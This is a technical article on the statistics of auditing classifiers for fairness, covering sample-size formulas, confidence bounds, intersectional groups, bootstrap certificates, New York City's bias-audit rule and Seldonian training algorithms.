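Making the failure probability δ ten times smaller less than doubles the required sample, because δ appears only inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. Each further tenfold reduction adds about the same number of cases. An auditor who can collect enough cases to run the audit at all can usually collect enough for a strict δ, but a tolerance ε set just above the classifier's true gap may require more cases than the auditor can collect. If the true gap is exactly ε, no sample is large enough, because the chance of a certificate never rises above δ.

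The same scale applies to detecting violations. Tang and colleagues show that in large samples, the power of their violation test depends on the distance beyond the tolerance multiplied by the square root of the group's sample size. A violation half as far beyond the tolerance therefore takes four times as many cases to detect. In the census example from Singh and colleagues, where the tolerance was zero, detecting a gap of about 9 points in positive predictions required 855 people. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points in the share of negative predictions that were correct required 846,671.

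These formulas assume the one-sided normal bound. The exact method, Clopper–Pearson, needs more data. If the population rates are 10% and 12%, its one-sided limits give a bound within 10 points in only about 60% of samples with 1,000 cases from group A and 200 from group B, so the certificate in the running example was partly luck. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need about 1,300 and 260 cases. With many groups, simulation is usually easier than a formula. An auditor who wants to keep adding cases until the bound is low enough needs bounds that stay valid under repeated checking.

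A small slack also makes the verdict sensitive to factors other than sampling. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reruns models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checks whether they still pass a fairness limit of 5 points. In one comparison, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the sampling interval contained the limit and in none of the 43 where the interval excluded it.

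### The smallest denominator dominates

With two-sided Hoeffding intervals, the certified bound in the running example is 17.1 points. Group B's half-width contributes 10.5 of these and group A's 4.7. Suppose the auditor collects more data and the observed gap stays at 2 points:

| Cases in group A | Cases in group B | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10.0 |
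| 10,000 | 200 | 13.9 |
| unlimited | 200 | 12.5 |

Adding 1,800 cases to group B lowers the bound by 7 points, while adding 9,000 to group A lowers it by about 3. Even if the auditor knew group A's rate exactly, the half-width of group B's interval would keep the bound above 12 points.

The margin in Hoeffding's bound on the difference depends on 1/n_A + 1/n_B, which equals 2 divided by the harmonic mean of the two sample sizes, 2n_A·n_B/(n_A + n_B). In the running example, the harmonic mean is 333, so comparing 1,000 cases with 200 is as precise as comparing 333 with 333. The harmonic mean is always between the smaller sample size and twice that size. If the two samples start out equal, adding cases to only one of them therefore can't narrow the margin more than doubling both would.

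Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, use this fact to set a minimum sample size for each group in an audit of demographic parity. Earlier results set a minimum for the total sample, which required assuming each group's share of it. Their proof uses Hoeffding's bound on the difference, whose failure probability is exp(−h·t²), where t is the margin and h is the harmonic mean of the two sample sizes. Since h is at least the size of the smaller sample, n_min, this probability is at most exp(−n_min·t²). To keep it at or below δ, ln(1/δ)/t² cases in the smaller group are always enough, whatever the size of the larger one. For t = 8 percentage points and δ = 5%, that is 469 cases.

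The full theorem covers a harder problem, in which the company intends to replace its model after the audit and the auditor has to find a permitted replacement with the same parity gap. The estimates then have to be accurate for every permitted model at once. If there are finitely many models, the required sample grows with 1/t² and with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does when an auditor divides δ among several candidates. For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu replace the number of models with a measure they call the SP dimension, which counts only the ways of labelling people that treat the two groups differently. For example, straight-line classifiers can label three points in eight ways, but only five of those count. These results show how the sample must grow, but their constants are too rough for planning an audit. For one fixed classifier, the simple bound above is enough.

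The harmonic mean of the group sizes also matters when the fairness criterion is a ratio, as a medical example shows. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calls a model fair if a 90% interval for the ratio of two groups' rates lies between 0.80 and 1.25. It assumes that the model performs identically in both groups and that a quarter of patients have the disease. For 80% power on the true positive rate, the test needs about 2,600 patients if the disadvantaged group makes up 10% of them, 1,200 if it makes up 25%, and 900 if it makes up half. The numbers of patients with the disease in the two groups are then 65 and 585, 75 and 225, and about 112 each. Their harmonic means are 117, 113 and 113, so the effective sample hardly changes even though the totals differ by a factor of almost three.

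Rare diseases shrink the denominator in the same way. Watson and colleagues calculate that, with the disadvantaged group at 25% of patients, a study needs about 600 patients if half have the disease, 3,100 if 10% do, and 30,700 if 1% do. Each of these samples contains about 300 people with the disease. One published lung cancer study had 1,465 patients, but only 6.1% were of Asian ancestry and a quarter of all patients had the mutation the model was meant to detect, which leaves about 22 Asian patients with the mutation. They calculate that this study could establish equivalence for the true negative rate but had little or no power for the true positive rate.

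Denominators this small are common. In a diabetes dataset, *Same Model, Different People* compares true positive rates by race using 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other. If both observed rates were 50%, a one-sided normal bound on the gap would still be about 19 points. The stays came from only 38 and 24 patients, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

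### Dividing labels and failure probability between groups

Suppose the auditor can pay for N usable cases in total and wants the smallest standard error for the difference. The quantity to minimise is σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B. Moving one case from group A to group B raises the first term by about σ_A²/n_A² and lowers the second by about σ_B²/n_B². The best split is the one at which these changes cancel, so

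n_A / n_B = σ_A / σ_B

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. At rates of 10% and 12%, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.32, so group B should get 52% of the cases, whatever its share of the population. If the running example's 1,200 cases had been split equally between the two groups, with the same observed rates, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound would have been 7.2 points instead of 9.1. Hoeffding's one-sided bound on the difference would have fallen from 11.5 points to 9.1, which is low enough for a certificate.

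In the census data that Singh and colleagues use, Black respondents make up 7% of the sample. Their figure of 855 people is for the optimal split, in which about 49% are Black. A simple random sample of the population would have to be nearly four times as large.

When usable cases differ in cost, the best number in each group is proportional to σ/√c, where c is the cost of one case. Costs differ for error rates because the auditor pays to label everyone sampled but can use only people with a particular label, which is 0 for the false positive rate. If a fraction q of a group has label 0, the auditor must label an average of 1/q people to get one usable case, so the best number of people to label is proportional to σ/√q. For the same σ, a group with a smaller share of usable members should therefore get more of the labelling budget.

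*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) objects that Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations in advance, and that an auditor who had them could work out the rates directly. It therefore uses the method as a benchmark for practical ones. The objection matters little when comparing two error rates, because sampling equal numbers from each group is close to optimal. At rates of 10% and 40%, an equal split needs only about 6% more cases than the best split, and it never needs more than twice as many. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the rates with a small pilot study, but warn that using it to design the main study can bias the results unless the auditor pools the data from both properly. An auditor who already has 1,000 cases from group A and 200 from group B can skip the pilot and use the next 800 labels on group B.

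The auditor can also divide δ unequally. With two groups, the one-sided bound fails with probability at most δ_A + δ_B, where each δ_g applies to both limits of that group. Giving the smaller group a larger share narrows the limit that matters most. For Hoeffding limits, the best division satisfies

δ_A·√(n_A ln(1/δ_A)) = δ_B·√(n_B ln(1/δ_B))

so each group's share is roughly proportional to 1/√n. In the running example, this gives 1.4% to group A and 3.6% to group B. The Hoeffding bound falls only from 15.9 to 15.7 points, and the Clopper–Pearson bound from 9.1 to about 8.9. An equal division of δ is good enough for most audits, while an unequal division of the data can cost several points. If the auditor does use unequal shares, they may depend on the group sizes but must not depend on how many errors the classifier made.

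### The WinoBias calculation

The method in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* requires 11,903 sentences to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy, which is 3.8 times the 3,160 in WinoBias and far more than the formulas above imply. Its 95% intervals are also much wider than necessary. They contained the true difference every time, even with 100 examples.

The coverage test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten genres, with each pair labelled by several people. Ethayarajh used these annotators in place of a classifier and measured how often they disagreed with the official label, treating each genre in turn as the protected group. Across the full dataset, each genre's disagreement rate differed by less than 3 points from the rate for the other genres. Ethayarajh ran the sampling experiment 20 times per genre.

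When the protected genre makes up 10% of a sample of 100, the part of the formula that allows for the heavy weight on a rare group gives a half-width of at least 24.6 points, before any variance is added. An interval that wide will almost certainly contain a difference of 3 points. The intervals narrow as the sample grows and as the genre's share of it rises from 10% to 50%.

The WinoBias estimate comes from the same inequality. To rule out a zero difference when the observed difference is t, the required number of examples is

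n > (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)) · ln(2/δ) / t²

Ethayarajh sets the largest cost C, that of a wrong answer, to 1, the smaller group's share γ to one half, the variance σ² to its maximum of 4, and t to 5 points. With the same C, γ and σ², a test on WinoBias could establish only a difference of 9.75 points or more.

Other methods give much lower figures for the same 5-point difference at 95% confidence, assuming two independent groups of equal size:

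| Method | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| Bernstein, maximal variance | 11,903 |
| Two separate Hoeffding intervals | 7,012 |
| Bernstein, error rates of 30% and 35% | about 3,930 |
| Hoeffding on the difference | 2,952 |
| Normal approximation, largest possible variance | about 1,540 |

Most of the excess comes from the weighted variable that the method assigns to each example. Here the variable is 0 for a correct answer and +2 or −2 for a wrong one, depending on the type of sentence. Its variance reaches 4 only when both error rates are 100%, which makes the difference between them zero. The variable still takes both +2 and −2 in that case, because the method treats the type of each sentence as random and counts that randomness as uncertainty about the difference.

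A dataset with a fixed, equal number of each type does not have that randomness. The largest possible variance on the same scale is then 1, which occurs when both error rates are 50%. Substituting 1 for 4 in Bernstein's formula reduces the requirement to about 3,050 sentences, close to the Hoeffding figure. Both figures are still about twice the normal approximation's because they come from general inequalities whose guarantees hold for finite samples.

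The weighting has a similar effect in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026). For a model chosen using the data, the paper gives a sufficient total sample size that grows with (1/p_A + 1/p_B)², where p is each group's share of the population. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's bound on the difference needs a total that grows only with 1/p_A + 1/p_B. With shares of five sixths and one sixth, that sum is 7.2, so squaring it multiplies the requirement by 7.2. Rare groups do need larger samples, as the paper says, but the square comes from the range of the weighted values, whose variance grows only in proportion to 1/p.

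The figures in the table don't allow for power. If the true difference is 5 points, the observed difference will be smaller than 5 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,140 sentences under the normal approximation. WinoBias has just enough, if its sentences behave like independent draws. Ethayarajh conceded that a tighter interval might exist, but expected current datasets to remain too small to detect small biases. That holds for a difference of 2 points, which requires about 9,600 sentences even under the normal approximation with no allowance for power.

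### What makes a bound wider than necessary

The certified bound differs from the observed gap partly because of real uncertainty and partly because of the method. The table builds up the loosest bound in the running example step by step. The last column repeats the calculation with 100 times as many cases and the same observed rates.

| Step | Bound with 1,000 and 200 cases | Bound with 100,000 and 20,000 cases |
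|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sampling error (one-sided Wald on the difference) | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| A separate limit for each group, joined by the union bound | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Exact binomial limits (Clopper–Pearson) | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Failure probability spent on limits that cannot matter | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| A looser inequality (Hoeffding) | 17.1 | 3.5 |

The 4.1 points of sampling error are unavoidable with this sample. Using a separate limit for each group adds 2.3 points because it allows for unfavorable sampling errors in both groups at once. If the normal approximation were exact, the resulting bound would fail in about 0.5% of samples, although δ is 5%.

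Exact limits add another 0.8 points, but only some of that is unnecessary. Thulin calculates that an exact one-sided limit lies about 1/(2n) further from the true rate, on average, than a good approximate one. For the two groups together, that difference comes to 0.3 points, and it arises because error counts are whole numbers. Most of the other 0.5 points corrects a flaw in the Wald limits, which don't account for the skew in the count of a rare error.

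The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider because error counts are discrete, but it also takes fewer cases than an approximate interval adjusted to guarantee coverage. In samples of 1,000 to 1,500, Thulin had to cut the Jeffreys interval's nominal failure probability from 5% to about 4% to guarantee its coverage. With that adjustment, the Jeffreys interval needs 186 more cases than Clopper–Pearson to reach a length of 4 points at a rate of 50%. Large samples still need an adjustment, because even with 2,000 cases the coverage of nominal 95% Jeffreys and Wilson intervals drops below 94% at some rates between 1% and 99%.

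Every step in the table shrinks as the sample grows, but at different rates. The amount that discreteness adds to the bound falls in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible. Sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n, as do the amounts added by separate limits, unneeded limits and Hoeffding's inequality, so these stay the same size relative to sampling error. Hoeffding's margin is 3.7 times the normal margin in both columns, so reaching the same bound with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 14 times as many cases, however large the audit.

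An auditor can remove most of that excess without labelling more people by choosing a better method before collecting the data. One-sided Clopper–Pearson limits give 9.1 points with 1,000 and 200 cases, and two-sided Hoeffding intervals would need about 4,500 and 900 to match that.

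## Many groups and intersecting groups

An auditor who compares men with women usually has hundreds of cases on each side, but dividing people by race, sex and age together leaves far fewer in each group. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 36 combinations. Including broader groups, such as all women or all Black defendants under 25, brings the total to 83. The 36 combinations average about 200 of the 7,214 defendants each, and only those who did not reoffend, roughly half, count towards a false positive rate. The sizes are also very uneven. Ferrara and colleagues found no Asian women under 25 and no Native American women under 25 when they divided the data this way.

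### Gaps that single attributes hide

Checking race, sex and age one at a time would avoid these small groups, but it can miss disparities between combinations of them, such as race and sex together. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a classifier gives positive predictions to all black men and all white women, and to nobody else.

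| Positive prediction rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, yet its rates of positive predictions for black men and black women differ by 100 percentage points. If the true labels are random, the error rates follow the same pattern. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally. Real cases are milder, but according to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by the same researchers found that common fairness algorithms often kept disparities within their limits for single attributes while leaving substantial gaps at the intersections.

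The auditor can't demand parity for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the set of people it misclassified. The auditor therefore has to choose the groups, or a rule that generates them, before seeing the errors.

### When the number of groups matters

A bound on the largest gap needs no correction for the number of groups, because it can fail only if at least one of two confidence limits is wrong. The auditor needs a correction when each group receives its own bound or certificate, since a reader may rely on any one of them. Suppose 58 groups all lie just outside the tolerance, and each has a 5% chance of a false certificate. The auditor should then expect about three false certificates. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

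The Bonferroni correction applies the union bound by giving each of K claims a failure probability of δ/K. For group B in the running example, the exact 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is 16.5% if this is the auditor's only claim and 20.8% if it is one of 58, which nearly doubles the margin above the estimate of 12%.

Correcting for more groups adds little to the required sample size, because K appears only inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. Kearns and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate 2^d averages to within ε from a sample that grows only in proportion to d/ε². Estimating each group's own rate takes more data, mainly because only its members count and intersecting groups are smaller. With 10 yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,024 full combinations. To get a half-width of 10 points for all of them at once, Hoeffding's formula requires 532 people in each, about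 three times as many as for a single group. The total is about 545,000 people, even if the groups are all the same size.

### Bounds for unlimited collections of groups

The Bonferroni correction requires a finite list of groups. An auditor who wants to cover every possible age range has infinitely many groups, but in a finite sample most of them contain exactly the same people as other ranges. With 1,000 people of different ages, age ranges can pick out only 500,501 different subsets, counting the empty one.

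The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a collection of groups is. It is the size of the largest set of people from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For age ranges it is 2. A range can include both, either or neither of two people of different ages, but with three people no range can include the youngest and the oldest while leaving out the one between them. If the VC dimension is v, the number of different subsets the groups can pick out from a sample of m people grows no faster than about m^v, so its logarithm grows no faster than about v ln m.

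Kearns and colleagues use this in a bound for all groups at once, on a weighted version of the gap:

weighted gap = (group's share of the population) × |group's rate − overall rate|

For error rates, the share counts only members with the relevant true label. For one fixed classifier, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's weighted gap in the sample is within

C √((v ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m)

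of its population value, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not specify the constant C, so it describes how the error shrinks but does not supply a number for a certificate. Even with C = 1, the result would be loose. For age ranges and 10,000 people, the formula gives 4.6 points. For a group with a tenth of the population, dividing by its share turns this into 46 points on the ordinary gap.

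The weighting makes the bound possible, because everyone in the sample contributes to the weighted gap. It also makes the criterion very lenient towards small groups. A limit of 1 point on the weighted gap allows an ordinary gap of 2 points for half the population, 20 points for a group with a 5% share, and any gap for a group with a 1% share. Ferrara and colleagues plotted weighted scores against group size for the COMPAS data and Adult, a census income dataset. No single cutoff on the score separated the groups with statistically significant disparities from the rest.

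Finding the worst group can also be hard. A computer can check 58 groups one by one, but Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a violation among all combinations of many yes-or-no attributes. In practice, an auditor can train a model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the model does better than a constant guess, the people it picks out, or everyone else, may form a group with a large gap. This is a good way to look for violations, but a failed search can't support a certificate, because the model may have missed the worst group.

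### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the necessary correction from the data. They define a group's disparity as

ε(G) = (average of L in group G) − θ

where L is any performance measure and θ is a target. Despite the symbol, ε(G) is not the tolerance ε. For false positive rates, G contains only people with a true label of 0, L is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise, and θ is the overall false positive rate. The auditor computes an estimate ε̂(G) for every group and wants a margin of error that holds for all of them together.

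Subtracting the same margin from every group's estimate fails when some groups are tiny. The margin would be the value that the largest error, the maximum of ε̂(G) − ε(G) over all groups, exceeds only 10% of the time. The auditor can't reliably work out the distribution of this largest error, because the estimates for tiny groups never converge. Even with the right value, the noisiest small group would determine the margin for every group.

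Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each error by the group's share of the population and by its share of the sample. A rate is a ratio, and those two shares are the denominators of the true and the estimated ratio, so multiplying by both removes the unstable divisions. The auditor then uses the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population:

1. Draw n people at random from the n people in the sample, with replacement.
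2. Recompute every group's disparity in this resample, including the target θ if it came from the data, and subtract the original estimate.
3. Multiply each difference by the group's share of the sample and its share of the resample, and record the largest product.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and let t* be the value that 90% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

The 90% lower bound for each group is ε̂(G) − t*/p², where p is the group's share of the sample. Upper bounds and two-sided intervals need only small changes. The bootstrap also accounts for overlap between groups, which Bonferroni ignores. Black women under 25 are also Black women, so the errors in the two estimates tend to move together. The largest of many related errors is smaller than the largest of the same number of independent ones.

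But dividing by p² makes the margins for small groups very wide, whereas an ordinary Wald margin grows only in proportion to 1/√p. The remedy is to divide each product in the third step by a scale factor proportional to p^(3/2), then multiply the margin by the same factor. The margin is then proportional to p^(3/2)/p², or 1/√p. For groups below a chosen share (1% in the experiments), the factor stays fixed because the estimates are too unstable to rescale.

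| Group's share of the sample | Margin without rescaling | Margin with rescaling | Wald margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 625 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 28 | 10 |

Each column shows a method's margin as a multiple of its margin for a group with half the sample. Rescaling makes the bounds for the largest groups somewhat looser but makes the bounds for other groups usable. The scale factor can also include each group's standard deviation, but Cherian and Candès recommend one common value because estimating the variance separately in small groups made the bounds less reliable.

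The guarantee is asymptotic and requires a bounded measure L and a collection of groups with finite VC dimension, such as intervals, rectangles or any finite list of groups.

### Certificates and flags

Cherian and Candès use different standards for certifying groups and for flagging them. For certificates, they control the familywise error rate, the probability of issuing at least one false certificate. An auditor can derive certificates from the simultaneous bounds or use a separate bootstrap test that gives only a yes or no for each group.

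For flags, which mark groups whose disparity exceeds the tolerance, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, at 10%. They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. The procedure gives each of K groups a p-value for the hypothesis that its disparity is within tolerance. It sorts these from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × 10%/K, and flags all groups up to that rank. With 58 groups, the threshold is 0.17% for the smallest p-value, as under Bonferroni, but 3.4% for the 20th.

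If an auditor flags 20 groups this way, about two of them may be false. That is acceptable for deciding where to investigate, but a regulator who wants to fine a company over one group needs stronger evidence. The proof covers non-overlapping groups or yes-or-no outcomes, with a known target. In a test on census data that broke some of these conditions, false flags stayed well under the 10% limit. If no list of groups exists, Cherian and Candès suggest using half the data to find candidate groups and the other half to test them.

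### Coverage in small samples

In one simulation, Cherian and Candès fitted a straight line to data that become noisier from left to right, and computed bounds with 90% nominal coverage on the average squared error in 55 overlapping intervals. Power here is the share of intervals with a true error below 0.5 whose bound was also below 0.5.

| People in the audit sample | Coverage, not rescaled | Coverage, rescaled | Power, not rescaled | Power, rescaled |
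|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4.3% | 14.9% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 8.1% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 25.6% | 60.8% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 37.8% | 74.3% |

Rescaling roughly doubles or triples the power. A simulation of 200 trials has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 88% coverage with 1,600 people is compatible with the nominal 90%, but the 81% coverage with 200 people is about four standard errors too low. Squared errors are harder to bound than yes-or-no outcomes, but this doesn't fully explain the low coverage. Coverage was also low in another experiment with yes-or-no outcomes and rescaled bounds, at 81.5% with 100 people and 84.5% with 400.

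The yes-or-no certificates had a similar problem. In the hardest setting, almost every group was exactly at the tolerance. The chance of at least one false certificate was supposed to be 10%, but it was 14.5% with 100 people, 17% with 400, and 9.5% with 1,600. When most groups were well away from the tolerance, that chance was usually below 10%.

Cherian and Candès defend the asymptotic approach by arguing that a finite-sample method "can only satisfy a conservative coverage guarantee", while theirs converges to exactly the stated level. They also describe the difference between nominal and actual coverage as minimal, even in small samples. The first point is fair, because excess caution reduces power. The second is hard to reconcile with their table, which shows a failure rate of 19% instead of 10%. That difference is not minimal for a certificate, which promises a maximum failure rate.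 In the sample of 200 people, the narrowest intervals had about 20 people each, and intersectional audits will often include groups that small.

Exact binomial limits with a Bonferroni correction are safer than the bootstrap for a formal certificate on a short list of groups. The bootstrap is more useful when there are many overlapping groups and all are reasonably large, or when the auditor is screening for problems.

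### What the bootstrap found in COMPAS

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended it by comparing positive predictive values, the share of defendants classified as high-risk who went on to reoffend. Using data on 2,525 Black and white defendants with high-risk scores, Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Their simultaneous intervals for combinations of race, sex and age supported parity for several Black subgroups but not all.

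They also looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, using data on 6,781 defendants. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. Among Black defendants, the flags were concentrated on younger people. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, whatever its race, so an audit by race alone would have missed much of the pattern. It also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for positive predictive values at least 5 points below the average. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may well reflect a single problem.

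### Groups too small to show a disparity

Ferrara and colleagues compare a group's positive prediction rate with that of everyone else, using a method that depends on the group's size. If there are at least 30 people with positive predictions and 30 with negative predictions both inside and outside the group, they use a Wald test. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian interval.

The Bayesian method starts from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the four proportions. The default prior treats every possible set of proportions as equally likely. Adding the observed counts gives another Dirichlet distribution, from which a computer draws many sets of proportions. Each set gives a difference between the group and everyone else. The middle 95% of these differences forms the credible interval. An interval that excludes zero counts as a violation.

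Results from the Adult data show why the Wald test can't handle very small groups:

| Group | People | Wald interval, points | Bayesian interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "Other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian-Pacific men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

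Neither of the two girls had a positive prediction, so the Wald formula assigned their group a variance of zero. The resulting interval is about one percentage point wide and indicates a violation from only two people. An ordinary bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two negative predictions can only produce negative predictions. Changing the cutoff from 30 made little difference. Across 20 random splits of the Adult data, the combined test found between 1,096 and 1,098 violations at every cutoff from 10 to 1,000, and 1,159 at a cutoff of 1.

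If a group is too small, no result can reveal a disparity. When 90% of the population gets a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, for the test to find that it is at a disadvantage. With a uniform prior, if none of a group's n members has a positive prediction, the upper limit for the group's positive prediction rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), which first falls below 10% at n = 35. When half the population gets negative predictions, the minimum is 5 people, and Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group of 10 would need at least 9 negatives. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the sizes below the minimum a "no-power zone".

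The test starts from the hypothesis of no disparity, so passing it doesn't certify a group. Certificates have their own minimum group size. Suppose the reference rate is known to be 10% and the tolerance is 10 points, so that the group's upper limit must be at most 20%. With exact 95% limits and no false positives, the minimum is 14 people. If the group is one of 58 that each get a certificate, the minimum is 32. A group with a true rate of 10% would have no false positives among 32 people only about 3% of the time.

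The size-adaptive test also uses the same significance level for every group and does not correct for the number of groups. If all 36 combinations in the COMPAS data were treated equally and had enough members to test, the auditor could expect about two false alarms.

### Why credible intervals can miss

Ferrara and colleagues describe their credible intervals as calibrated for any sample size, which is true only on average over the prior. If the proportions were drawn from that prior, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. A confidence interval, by contrast, must reach its stated coverage at every possible value of the proportions, including the true values for the group being audited.

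The difference can be large at a single rate. For a group of 20 people and a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.12% to 16% if the sample contains no events, and it starts higher if there are any. If the true rate is 0.1%, every possible interval misses it, so the coverage is zero. Very low rates contribute little to the average coverage over all rates from 0 to 1, but they are common for rare errors. The interval for the two girls in the Adult data has a similar flaw because it starts at −19.0 points, which excludes the observed difference of about −19.8.

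### Borrowing data from other groups

A more informative prior can narrow these intervals. The usual approach is partial pooling, which combines a group's own results with those of other groups. If a group has k events among n people and the overall rate is r̄, a simple pooled estimate is

(k + m·r̄) / (n + m)

The overall rate r̄ is given as much weight as data from m people. A large group's estimate therefore hardly changes, while a small group's moves most of the way towards r̄. If the groups have similar true rates, pooling considerably reduces the average estimation error, because an extreme rate in a tiny group is then more likely to be due to chance than to a real difference.

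But an intersectional audit is meant to find groups that differ from the rest. Suppose a group of 10 people has a true false positive rate of 40%, the overall rate is 12% and m is 20. The pooled estimate will average 21%, which shrinks the apparent gap from 28 points to 9. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, a model that used race and sex separately to predict the rate for each combination would predict 50% for all of them and pull every estimate towards parity. Understating gaps in this way could lead to a certificate of fairness for an unfair model.

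Ferrara and colleagues tried a prior based on each group's share of positive labels in the training data. Its weakest version cut the interval for the two girls from about 68 points wide to 25. But the interval is for the classifier's predictions, not people's true labels. Using this prior therefore assumes that the classifier gives each group roughly the right number of positive predictions, which an audit is supposed to test. Pooled estimates are better suited to deciding which groups to sample next.

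### New York City's two-percent rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires the auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divide each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. The section does not require confidence intervals or set a minimum impact ratio.

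An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) write in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that this follows the federal guidelines on employee selection. They add that employers with too little historical data for a statistically significant audit may use test data.

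In the city's own worked example, the exclusion can raise the lowest impact ratio from below four-fifths to above it. Among 2,571 applicants, the lowest ratio for any combination is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would raise that ratio to 0.90. The auditor may exclude this group and two others, which leaves 0.806, for Black men, as the lowest ratio. The exact 95% interval for a rate of 7 in 17 runs from 18% to 67%, so the ratio of 0.789 is not evidence that the tool discriminates, nor does excluding it show that the tool is fair.

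A percentage is also a poor measure of whether a group is too small. The city's second example has 168 applicants, so a category of 4 people makes up 2.4% and the auditor must include it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could drop a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a precise estimate. A rule based on the width of the interval would avoid both problems, and the auditor could report "insufficient data" for the smallest groups instead of leaving their ratios blank.

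The rules took effect in July 2023 and are still in force. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists no amendment to them among its planned changes to consumer protection rules. Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, says the department now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The alert advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

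## Training methods that return only models that pass the test

A developer who trains a classifier and then audits it may learn only at the end that it fails, even if the training method penalised the gap. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed making the test part of the training method, so that the method returns only models that pass. They call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

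The user supplies a failure probability δ and a measure g, which is positive when a model behaves unacceptably. For a limit on the gap, g is the gap minus ε. If a(D) is what algorithm a returns when it trains on dataset D, the requirement is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Only D is random, so the probability describes repeated training runs on new datasets. With δ = 5%, a developer who trained on 1,000 separate datasets should expect at most 50 runs to return an unfair model.

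### The algorithm

The basic version has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into candidate data and safety data.
2. Using only the candidate data, choose one model, the candidate. It should be as accurate as possible among the models that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Run the candidate on the safety data and compute an upper confidence bound on its gap, with failure probability δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most ε. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

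Step 3, the safety test, is the same test an auditor would use for a fairness certificate, with the safety data as the held-out data. Returning "no solution found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returned a model would meet the requirement. To be useful, an algorithm must also return accurate models often.

### Why unfair models rarely get through

The algorithm returns an unfair model only if the candidate's gap is greater than ε and the bound B is at most ε. In that case B is below the true gap, so the confidence bound has failed. Let C be the candidate data. Once C is fixed, the candidate is fixed too, and the safety data are an independent sample that played no part in choosing it. The ordinary guarantee for a single finished model therefore applies:

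P(B < the candidate's gap | C) ≤ δ

This holds for every possible C, so it also holds on average over all of them. The probability of returning an unfair model is therefore at most δ.

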